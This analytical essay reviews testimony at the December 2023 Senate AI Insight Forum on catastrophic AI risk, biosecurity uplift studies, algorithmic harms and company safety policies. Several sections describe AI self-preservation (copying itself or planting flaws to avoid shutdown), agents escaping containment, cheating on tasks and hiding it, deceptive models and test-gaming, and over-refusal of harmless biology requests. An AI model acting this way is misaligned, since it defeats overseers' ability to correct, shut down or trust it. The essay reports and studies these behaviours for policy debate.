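Almost any goal would give a system a similar reason to avoid being turned off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Bengio thought that an advanced system might therefore copy itself to other computers, gain people's trust or plant security flaws in important networks, even without any hostility toward people.

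People could also lose control without any such conflict. Bengio expected AI to become faster and cheaper than human decision-makers, and organisations to rely on it more because their competitors did. Checking its decisions takes time and money, so they would check less. Each organisation's choice might be sensible, but together these choices could leave nobody in charge. This is perhaps the easiest of his scenarios to believe, but his proposals deal with it least, because people could hand over too many decisions to AI even if a regulator had approved every system as safe.

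### Why the developer should have to prove safety

Bengio and Russell wanted governments to regulate powerful AI as they regulate medicines, which a maker must show to be safe before selling. As under Max Tegmark's licensing plan, a company would have to keep a model off the market if the regulator was unsure it was safe. Bengio also expected companies to spend much more on safety research if they could not sell a model without it.

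Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague for a legal requirement. He therefore asked for proof that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, which he called red lines. His examples were:

- copying itself or breaking into other computers
- revealing classified information that matters to national security
- defaming real people.

A system that crossed one of these lines would come off the market immediately, and its provider might also have to pay a fine. At the July hearing, Russell said he thought this would work because a company would have to demonstrate that its system would never do the same thing again, and could go out of business if it could not. The company would then have a strong reason to find out how its system works, or to build one it could understand. He said no government agency could match the money going into AI, so he wanted a rule that would make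 companies spend their own money on safety.

The rule against defamation makes sense as a test of control, though it looks out of place beside self-replication. A developer that cannot stop a chatbot from falsely accusing people of crimes can hardly promise that a more capable system will never break into a computer. Strict enforcement could have taken ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, off the market, because in 2023 it had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of paying bribes. Russell told the July hearing that difficulty was "no excuse". However, a developer might comply by using a filter to block people's names, without learning anything about how the model works.

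Bengio wanted the government to have more direct powers, including the power to stop an advanced model's development as well as its deployment. Developers would need authorisation for any system powerful enough to be dangerous. He also proposed giving the regulator a secure, one-way off-switch, presumably meaning that neither the company nor the AI system could reverse a shutdown. He did not expect any one safeguard to be perfect, and presented the switch as one of several layers.

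To enforce this, officials would have to know who was building which systems. Bengio pointed out that governments know where uranium is, and he wanted them to know as much about advanced models and the chips and data centres behind them. President Biden's October order was a start, but Bengio noted that it required companies to report and imposed no controls.

The regulator would also need to choose which models to examine. Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, but a developer can calculate how much computation the training will use. Bengio therefore supported a compute threshold as a rough guide to danger. He accepted that regulators would have to adjust it as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with an eighth of the computation, so a threshold of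 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ to cover it. Zachary Lipton had criticised rules based on a model's number of parameters for much the same reason.

| Question | Russell | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| When must the developer show safety? | Before release | Before full training and before deployment |
| What must it show? | Proof that the system will not cross the red lines | Scientific evidence that the system is sufficiently safe |
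| Which systems does this cover? | All AI systems, for the basic rules | Systems with the potential for great harm, with compute as a guide |
| What happens if a system is unsafe? | Removal from the market, and possibly fines | The government stops development or triggers the off-switch |
| What about open models? | Every copy registers itself and contains termination code | A regulator decides whether the developer may publish |

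### Before training or before release

Russell's argument has a gap. He had concluded that further development towards AGI was an unacceptable risk, but his proposed rule would require proof only before release, when a company wanted to sell the system. A system that could break into other computers might do so from inside the company's own laboratory. He had told the July hearing that governments might register large training runs, but registering a run would not stop it.

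Bengio's earlier deadline closes that gap, but it is unclear how anyone can show that a model is safe before it exists. Bengio himself wrote that people often do not know an advanced system's properties until they have built it. His wording, "prior to full training", suggests a partial answer. A developer could train a smaller version, or stop partway through, and use the results to predict how the full model would behave. This would work if dangerous abilities developed gradually, but Bengio had told the July hearing that the leap to ChatGPT surprised him and many other experts.

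In his July testimony, Bengio had asked for a documented safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards. That is probably the most workable version of his December proposal. If a training run exceeded the forecast, the company could stop it, and the company would have to convince the regulator again before release. Tegmark's plan was similar, with audits before training.

### Open models

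Both men worried about open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Russell wrote that such models dramatically increased all the risks from existing language models that he had listed. Bengio thought publishing the most capable ones could lead to catastrophic misuse and raise the risk of losing control. But he also thought a single closed system far ahead of the rest would make an excessive concentration of power more likely. At the July hearing he said he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" throughout his career, but he quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Amodei said the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, and that he worried more about those of the next two or three years.

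They disagreed about how to regulate open models. Bengio wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to weigh the benefits and dangers and decide whether a powerful model could be open. Russell would have allowed open models if every copy registered itself and contained code that a regulator could use to shut it down. But he had also written that it was trivially easy to remove an open model's safeguards, and anyone who could do that could presumably remove the shutdown code too.

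In his July testimony, Russell made the more ambitious proposal that computers run only programs known to be safe, instead of running any program not identified as malicious, as they do today. At first, the hardware might only check for a digital signature from an authorised producer. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety that the hardware could check quickly. Governments might be able to enforce this because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

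Russell called the switch "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. The early version would also give whoever approves the signatures power over what everyone else can run. Russell preferred attached proofs partly because they would not need a licensing authority, but nobody knew how to write such a proof for a large language model.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian had warned at the second forum about leaving advanced AI to a few companies. Bengio shared that concern but did not think publishing the most capable models was the way to address it.

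### Bengio's public laboratories

Bengio proposed that several liberal democracies each host government-funded, non-profit laboratories that would build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), work on alignment and share what they learned. If one laboratory's system fell into the wrong hands or escaped control, the others could use theirs to defend against it. Boards with members from civil society, universities and other countries would help prevent abuses of power.

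He had already suggested a network of laboratories at a hearing in July, though he thought then that "non-governmental" bodies should ideally lead it, and he spoke more of countermeasures than of building frontier models. He said the work could start among the G7 countries, or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Several countries would take part in case one of them stopped being a democracy. He also thought that a body defending humanity shouldn't have to make a profit.

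Having more laboratories makes it less likely that all of them lose control of their systems, but more likely that at least one does. If there are five laboratories and each independently has a 10% chance of losing control, the chance that all five do is only 0.001%, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. The plan therefore makes sense if the remaining laboratories can contain a system that escapes, but is a bad idea if a single escape would be a catastrophe. The failures might not be independent, because laboratories that share their methods may also share their mistakes. Bengio did warn against starting a race before there was more progress on control.

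### What the evidence in 2023 could support

No AI system had escaped its developers' control in the way Bengio described. He acknowledged this, writing that there was a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers researchers had not reproduced in a laboratory. His evidence consisted of theoretical results on reward hacking, experiments on smaller systems, and developers' inability to verify what goals their training produced. It was good evidence that alignment was unsolved, but much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe was.

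Neither Bengio's nor Russell's statement gave a probability of losing control of AI, although Russell discussed such estimates, known as p(doom), and financial interest. At the July hearing, Bengio said that good regulation might reduce the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He said this came from his calculations but did not explain them or give a starting figure. If the chance were 10%, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, which is still high for a disaster on that scale. He wanted defensive AI partly because some risk would remain.

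Bengio therefore argued for acting as a precaution, since the scenarios were uncertain but the harm could be enormous. A critic could object that this would justify blocking any technology for which someone can imagine a terrible outcome, but Bengio said AI was different because its leading developers themselves admitted that it could cause extreme harm, and because they understood their own products much less than other engineers understand theirs.

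Bengio wrote that he and his fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and Yann LeCun, expected AGI in anything from a few years to a few decades. The three disagreed about the danger. LeCun has said that he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026).

One of Russell's examples supports both sides of the debate about loss of control. He and his colleagues had shown that an average player could beat a Go program far stronger than any human by using an unusual but legal style of play. This is a reason to distrust safety tests, because a system that performs well in ordinary conditions may still behave badly in strange ones. It also suggests that AI systems that look superhuman may be easier to defeat than expected.

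### Can anyone prove that such a system is safe?

A more practical objection is that nobody could have met the standard. Russell conceded in July that researchers did not know how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity, and he thought existing safety training failed all the time. If a company could not show that its system met the criteria, his answer was "so be it". An opponent could fairly call this a ban on the most advanced AI until the science improves, and Russell would probably not have minded. But the comparison with medicines makes the proposal sound more familiar than it is.

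Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects on the evidence of trials. Nuclear regulators also accept some risk. Russell told the July hearing that reactor designers once had to show that they could expect a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the requirement was now once in 10 million years. Engineers can calculate such risks because they understand the materials and designs. Russell preferred methods that offer mathematical guarantees, and said that the understanding needed for AI was in its infancy.

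Bengio's standard was easier to defend because he asked for scientific evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe", and accepted that a perfect guarantee might never be possible. But he left the regulator to decide how much evidence was enough. An AI system that could recognise a test might also behave well only until the test was over, whereas a drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial. Amodei's warning at the hearing that regulation will be "a rubber stamp" if nobody can measure the danger applies to both proposals.

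### Why not just unplug it?

Bengio questioned the common suggestion that a developer could simply turn off an AI system that behaves dangerously, because the developer might not want to. An unscrupulous developer might have told the system to do harm, and an honest one might be making so much money from it that it kept putting off the decision. This is a good reason to give someone outside the company an off-switch.

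The switch would not help much if the system had already copied itself to computers the regulator did not know about. Bengio listed such copying among the ways an advanced system might try to avoid a shutdown. His other proposals, such as tracking data centres and checking models for self-replication, would have to prevent the copying earlier. In a later podcast for the World Economic Forum, he again said that people "could not just pull the plug".

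The switch could also be dangerous. If hospitals and banks depended on one model, regulators would hesitate to turn it off, and hackers would have a reason to attack the switch. Bengio called for a secure switch, but neither he nor Russell discussed how a country would cope after using it.

### Later evidence and where the two men stand now

AI has progressed at least as fast as the two men feared. In July 2023, Russell listed among the weaknesses of language models that they could not reliably add long numbers. Models now solve research problems in mathematics. Bengio has argued that it is absurd for the leading companies to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in April 2026.

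There is also more evidence that AI systems act against instructions and hide it. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) had already discussed deception and self-preservation in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He described more serious cases in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating, and that many independent experts had validated these reports.

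The agents were apparently trying to do well at a task, which makes this a milder form of the reward hacking he described in 2023. The incidents answer the old objection that nobody had seen such behaviour outside theory and small experiments, though they don't show that an AI system could take over from people or survive for long outside its developer's control. They also make test results harder to trust, because an agent that conceals its cheating may look safe to the people who check it. If any of the agents were still in development, Russell's deadline, which was release, would have come too late for them, and Bengio's earlier deadline looks wiser.

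Tests do sometimes work. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. But OpenAI was judging its own product. Russell and Bengio had asked for a regulator with the power to make the same decision, and no regulator had it.

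Russell now regrets the word "alignment", which he says he first used in this sense in 2014. In InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, he says people take the word to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, a goal he considers unattainable. He proposes that AI systems remain uncertain about their goals, because a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to let anyone stop it. An uncertain machine can take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it has misunderstood what people want.

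Russell is also more worried about open models. In November 2026 he said that within a year they could be as dangerous as giving weapons to billions of people. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he still wants chip makers to build in a security lock that nobody can remove.

Bengio's demands have changed little. He told the Security Council that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He still wanted licences, and asked for compulsory liability insurance and shared incident reporting. That same month he said humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those for nuclear weapons, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

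Bengio is more hopeful about the technical problem. He told Fortune that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His method, which he calls Scientist AI, is to train a system to understand and predict the world honestly without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. Bengio has since extended the design and believes it can also produce a capable agent with the same safety guarantees. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice and think the work may come too late, because frontier AI advances so fast and costs so much to match.

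Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). It is the closest thing yet to the network of public laboratories he described to the senators, though it is only one organisation. In his 2023 statement, Russell cited an estimate that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to build AGI in the first three months of that year. LawZero's funding is less than 1.5% of that.

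## December 2023: biological risk, present harms and the call for measurement

Two other university researchers at the eighth forum raised quite different concerns from those of Bengio and Russell. Alexander Titus of the University of Southern California (USC) asked how much AI adds to the risk of a biological attack, and thought nobody could yet say. Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia wrote about the harm that automated decisions were already causing. Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown also attended, but her contribution is largely unknown because Senator Chuck Schumer's office posted no statement from her.

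### Titus's question about the baseline

Titus led a USC group that develops tests of what AI can do in the life sciences. He had earlier run biotechnology strategy at the Department of Defense, and he sat with Senator Young on a national commission on biotechnology. *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* (2023) discussed a single doomsday scenario, in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon or start a pandemic.

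By then several teams had asked chatbots for help with such plans and received information an attacker might find useful. Titus accepted this but thought it meant little without a comparison, because if an attacker could find the same information with a search engine, the chatbot might add only convenience. He said he asked every team how much of the chatbot's information was already on the internet, and that as far as he knew, nobody had checked.

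Researchers call the missing quantity uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than without it. It can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. If AI raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to four in a million, the chance has quadrupled but the increase is tiny. Raising it from 20% to 30% is a ratio of only 1.5, but it adds far more danger.

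Titus also wanted Congress to treat two kinds of AI separately. Chatbots make existing knowledge easier to reach, so they might let more people attempt what experts can already do. Biological design tools, such as the protein model AlphaFold, help scientists engineer biological systems, so they might let skilled people make something new. President Biden's order had already made a similar distinction by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models.

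He suggested a different baseline for each. For chatbots, researchers would check how easily people could find the same information online. For design tools, they would measure how well AI creates entirely new sequences rather than improving known ones. They would also test whether AI-generated sequences get past DNA manufacturers' checks more easily than sequences designed by an expert. Titus supported stronger checks at these companies because a design is harmless until someone makes it.

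### Violet teams and the cost of overreaction

Titus wanted to expand red teaming into "violet teams", which would also consider the downsides of a restriction and how AI could help with defence. Economists would estimate the cost of acting and of not acting. Doctors and drug developers would explain which treatments a rule might delay, and patients, ethicists and social scientists would have a say too. He complained that the debate so far had mainly involved AI developers and biosecurity specialists.

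His own doomsday scenario was that fear would lead to unnecessary restrictions. People would die because a drug arrived late or never, and others would go hungry because food production stopped improving. He added that AI might help scientists respond quickly to a new disease, so limiting it could weaken the country's defences.

These drawbacks are plausible, but Titus gave no figures for them, and his demand for a baseline applies to his own warning too. There is now some evidence that safeguards can go too far. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% because its model was stopping too much harmless work. The company kept its limits on virology and toxicology. Biomedical organisations can now apply for a version with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude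 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company can loosen a filter within weeks, but Congress would take much longer to amend a law, which is a reason to take Titus's warning seriously when writing one.

### What Casagrande's firm had found

Rocco Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that had been testing chatbots since February 2023, first for Anthropic. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he reported that Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that might stop an attacker. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. The models often made mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Casagrande was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable they were.

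Gryphon had also worked with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on the comparison that Titus thought nobody had made. Teams with similar experience planned an attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The teams with a chatbot did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and agreed with Titus that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment. RAND's published study, presumably the finished version of this experiment, had 15 teams and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were, according to a later review by Amazon researchers.

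Another of Gryphon's tests weakens the case for waiting for better evidence. The firm asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of a model that simulated its performance several months or a year earlier. The simulated older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already exist. A careful experiment takes months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time it is finished. Titus could answer that Gryphon noticed the trend only because it measured more than one version.

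### What later comparisons have measured

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The researchers switched off some of the models' safeguards. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

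Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but the AI group got further through nearly every stage of the work. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

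One explanation was that novices lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice also contributed. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that no more than 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

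Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Casagrande had predicted much the same about errors, although another trial would be needed to show that better advice leads to better laboratory work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to keep people safe.

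AI helped far more with written problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a commentary, noted that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. But experts often did worse, so the low scores may mainly reflect how hard the questions were.

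For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks on paper, 139 of them in biology. Some used an unreleased model and others an ordinary search engine, and the experts who graded the plans did not know which tool each participant had used. The researchers found no material uplift in biology, the least worrying of the four areas they tested. The others were chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only the radiological results crossed their threshold. Amazon then changed the model and tested it again.

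To meet their threshold, a model had to help both people who started from nothing and people who were revising an existing plan. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. This guarded against false alarms, but a model that greatly helped beginners and did nothing for people with a plan would not have met the threshold.

Fewer studies have looked at trained biologists. Anthropic ran a trial in 2026 in which 12 biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol with its Claude Mythos Preview model. They did significantly better than six who had only the internet, but made an average of 4.3 mistakes that would each have ruined the procedure. Nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol.

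In a later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's safety report. The model seems to save experts a good deal of time without making their plans feasible.

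Anthropic's overall judgement is more worrying than most of these numbers. In its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Anthropic said the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. In June it had said that an earlier model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it called its judgement about new weapons much less clear than before.

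### Does the baseline exist now?

After the forum, Senator Young told reporters that he wanted a way to measure the levels of risk between "doomsday" and "not doomsday", the Washington Examiner reported in *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Researchers now have part of such a method for chatbots. They routinely compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, a comparison that Titus thought nobody had made in 2023. But they have no common scale for measuring how the risk changes from one model to the next.

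One reason is that they don't all compare AI with the same thing. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. The developers of the AI model Beam compared it with another model, Kimi K3, in a trial of 20 people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the trial cannot establish that because it had no internet-only group.

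Comparing each model only with the one before could also hide a gradual increase. If five successive models each help an attacker 10% more than the last, every step looks small, but the total increase is 61%. Using a fixed starting point, such as 2023, avoids this as long as researchers can still reconstruct what people could do then.

The studies also measure different groups of people doing different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing results from written tests and laboratory work, and recommends separate figures for each kind of user. A state weapons programme might gain little relative to its existing abilities, but that small gain could matter more than a large gain for a novice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with experts at writing protocols, but a model can write better protocols than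 an expert without helping a person much in practice.

Trials with experts are particularly hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs them, that they follow no common standard and that outsiders cannot repeat them. A model might also recognise that it is in a trial and do worse than it could. Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices is arguably closer to what Titus wanted. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the method as repeatable and the result as a "snapshot" of what novices could do. A baseline in Titus's sense would need a series of such snapshots.

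There is less evidence on design tools, which have become harder to distinguish from chatbots. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a sequence-design task that 57 skilled people had also attempted, and the model scored higher than three-quarters of them. The company also tests whether its models can get designs past DNA screening. This testing is close to another of Titus's requests, but it doesn't compare the results with an expert's designs.

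Actual misuse may also differ from the trials, the biggest of which have studied novices. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This doesn't prove that any of them meant to build such a weapon.

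### Cummings and the harm in the data

*A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Cummings, 2023) started with people whom AI had already hurt. Cummings thought the word "trauma" was missing from the discussion. She used "data trauma" for the lasting effects of biased or unjust automated decisions on people's minds, bodies, families and communities. Old records can carry past mistreatment into new decisions, because datasets "do not have the luxury of historical amnesia". She used "generative trauma" for harm from generative AI, which could spread abuse and harassment much faster and more widely.

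Cummings wanted auditors to take this into account when they test AI systems, and to involve the communities that the systems affect. An ordinary audit could find that the hospital tool gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick white patients. Under her approach, auditors might also ask what happened to patients who went without care, whether they still trusted the hospital, and what the developer owed them. She called this last obligation a "duty of repair".

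Cummings asked how the country could prepare for large-scale risks before they arose, and mentioned algorithms that might go rogue. But what she called the "doomsday script" consisted of distorted reality, extremism and fantasies of destruction. It seems that people and AI can create this kind of doomsday together by spreading fear and falsehood, even without a machine more capable than humans.

The statement is stronger on what auditors overlook than on what they should do. Cummings did not explain how to measure trauma, who would carry out the audits or what law would require them. Titus's question about a baseline is useful here too, because a human official can also refuse someone a benefit unfairly. Researchers would need to compare people turned down by software with people turned down by staff. If the software did more damage, or did similar damage to far more people, Cummings's case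 would be much stronger.

She and Titus both wanted more kinds of people involved in testing. He worried that technical experts would restrict too much, while she worried that they would miss harm they had never experienced.

### Haven and Bell on neglected harms

Janet Haven ran Data & Society, a non-profit that studies the social effects of technology, and advised the president as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she argued that Congress should start with harms it could already document, such as racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She argued that laws against these harms would create the habits and institutions needed to catch new risks later.

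Haven thought that doomsday scenarios belonged on the same spectrum as other risks and did not need a separate approach to regulation. Policymakers had good reason to act against nuclear war because everyone knew what nuclear weapons did to people. There was no such evidence for an uncontrollable AI, and Haven called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable".

Haven's own example shows that this objection goes too far. Haven cited researchers' tests of whether generative AI could help create new poisons as a good way to learn about an existential threat. Such tests can provide evidence about part of a catastrophe that has not happened. The objection is stronger against scenarios that nobody can yet test.

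Haven's proposals were more useful to both sides. Haven wanted Congress to require testing before release, reports on a system's effects, and information about the data behind language models. Developers could then remove dangerous material before training. Haven also said nobody should use a system that proved unsafe or ineffective or violated people's rights, and pointed out that people worried about extinction needed the option of not using a system as much as anyone.

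Haven also questioned whether alignment was the right goal. Like Bengio, Haven saw that an obedient system could still serve a malign government, and added that it could also make a profit at the public's expense. Bengio proposed his network of laboratories in response, while Haven wanted Congress to give the public a say in what AI is for, and sometimes to make companies put the public's wishes ahead of their business interests.

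Okezue Bell was president of Fidutam, a civil society group with more than 1,500 members. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* told Congress to reject the "false choice" between near-term and long-term risks. It warned of "digital sweatshops", in which people in poor communities do repetitive work to maintain AI models for little or no pay. It argued that democracy could collapse if Congress ignored such exploitation, unfair algorithms and unaligned AI.

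Fidutam thought AGI was becoming more plausible, and it had recruited members of a student alignment group and consulted the Future of Life Institute. It accused effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, of drawing money and attention away from groups that work on algorithmic injustice. Fidutam's claim that present harms grow into a collapse is plausible for disinformation and mass surveillance. It is harder to see how fixing a biased hiring tool would make a highly capable system obey its operators, and Fidutam asserted this connection without explaining it.

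### The case for putting catastrophe first

Malo Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) said that general AI systems would be different from earlier technology, so Congress could not reuse its "playbook" of the past fifty years. The best reply to Haven extends this point by noting that regulators usually learn from accidents. They can withdraw a biased hospital tool, compensate patients and write a better rule. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, regulators will not be able to correct their mistake.

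The nuclear comparison can also support this side. Much of the evidence about what nuclear weapons do to people came from two destroyed cities, so a lawmaker who waits for equally clear evidence about AI would get it only after a disaster. Casagrande's work suggests that even good tests may give too little warning when models improve quickly. None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely, and Haven could reply that the same reasoning would let a speculative danger take priority over any real one.

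Prioritizing catastrophic risks doesn't require ignoring other problems. Bourgon told the Washington Examiner that there was general agreement about challenges that already needed attention. The practical question is whether one law could address both those challenges and catastrophic risks.

The two sides could share a good deal, including tests before release, outside auditors, incident reports and the power to refuse a system that fails. They would still need different rules about which systems to check and when:

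| | Unfair decisions | Loss of control | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Any tool that decides about people, however simple | The most capable models | Capable models, design tools and DNA suppliers |
| When someone checks | Before use and regularly afterwards | Before or during training, and before release | Before release, and when a customer orders DNA |
| What happens after a failure | The user stops relying on the tool and reviews past decisions | The developer stops training or shuts the model down | The company blocks the request or refuses the order |

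A compute threshold would not cover the two-variable formula that predicts crime, and an audit of hospital software would not reveal what a laboratory was training. Congress could pass both kinds of law, so Bell was right in principle that it faced a false choice. But an agency has limited staff, and a law that applied the same test to everything might have the vagueness that Zachary Lipton had warned about.

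Biological risk also calls for checks on DNA orders, which work the same way whether a customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Such checks therefore make sense even if AI's uplift turns out to be small, and both Titus and people who feared a catastrophe could support them. Nearly three years after the forum, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still found gaps in federal rules on DNA screening and dangerous research, and noted that Anthropic had blocked the scientists voluntarily.

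## December 2023: what executives, investors and advocates said, and the exchange in the room

Seven of the 17 guests at the eighth forum came from companies or investment firms, and five came from universities, including Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's policy centre. Among the business guests, scientists from Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to prepare for a catastrophe, while the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado thought the fear of one was already doing harm. Malo Bourgon, who ran a non-profit, was the most alarmed guest.

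### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the senators that existing AI systems were not an imminent concern. But he thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. He admitted that almost everyone who has said such things about their own work has been wrong. He took the idea seriously because models improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. The computation used to train the largest ones had been growing tenfold every year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was room for that growth to continue.

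Some of Anthropic's research dealt with problems that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had raised. Anthropic intended to reproduce some of the dangers in a laboratory by training traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, and to measure how these traits changed with model size. It was also studying a form of training that rewards a model for mastering each step of a task instead of for the final result. A model that gets no credit for an answer it reached by cheating has less incentive to cheat. Kaplan thought this method might be the most promising way to build safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond.

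He argued that Anthropic had to build frontier models to do such research, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. He recognised that this could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a balancing act. The argument is awkward because any company that considers itself careful can use it to justify competing to build frontier models.

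Anthropic's main safeguard was the Responsible Scaling Policy it had published in September. The policy sorts models into levels, loosely based on the government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. As a model's potential for catastrophe rises, Anthropic must meet stricter security standards and give stronger evidence of safety. If its models improve too fast for it to comply, the policy implicitly requires the company to pause training of more powerful ones. Kaplan hoped other leading laboratories would adopt the same approach and compete to be safe.

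Mądry outlined a similar plan, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was still in development. It would set thresholds that trigger changes in how OpenAI secures, develops and releases its models. His team would start by tracking persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would also search for other dangers nobody had listed yet. He wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and forecasts, much as Alexander Titus did for biology.

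Under both plans, the company would choose the thresholds, run the process and decide what the results meant. Kaplan called such policies a possible prototype for regulation, but neither he nor Mądry asked Congress to require licences or outside audits, or to create a regulator. Mądry had taken a different position in March 2023, when he still spoke as a professor. He told a congressional hearing that government should not "abdicate" its responsibilities and leave the future of AI to Big Tech alone, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*. He may still have believed this in December, when he was speaking for OpenAI.

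### Ng's one in ten million

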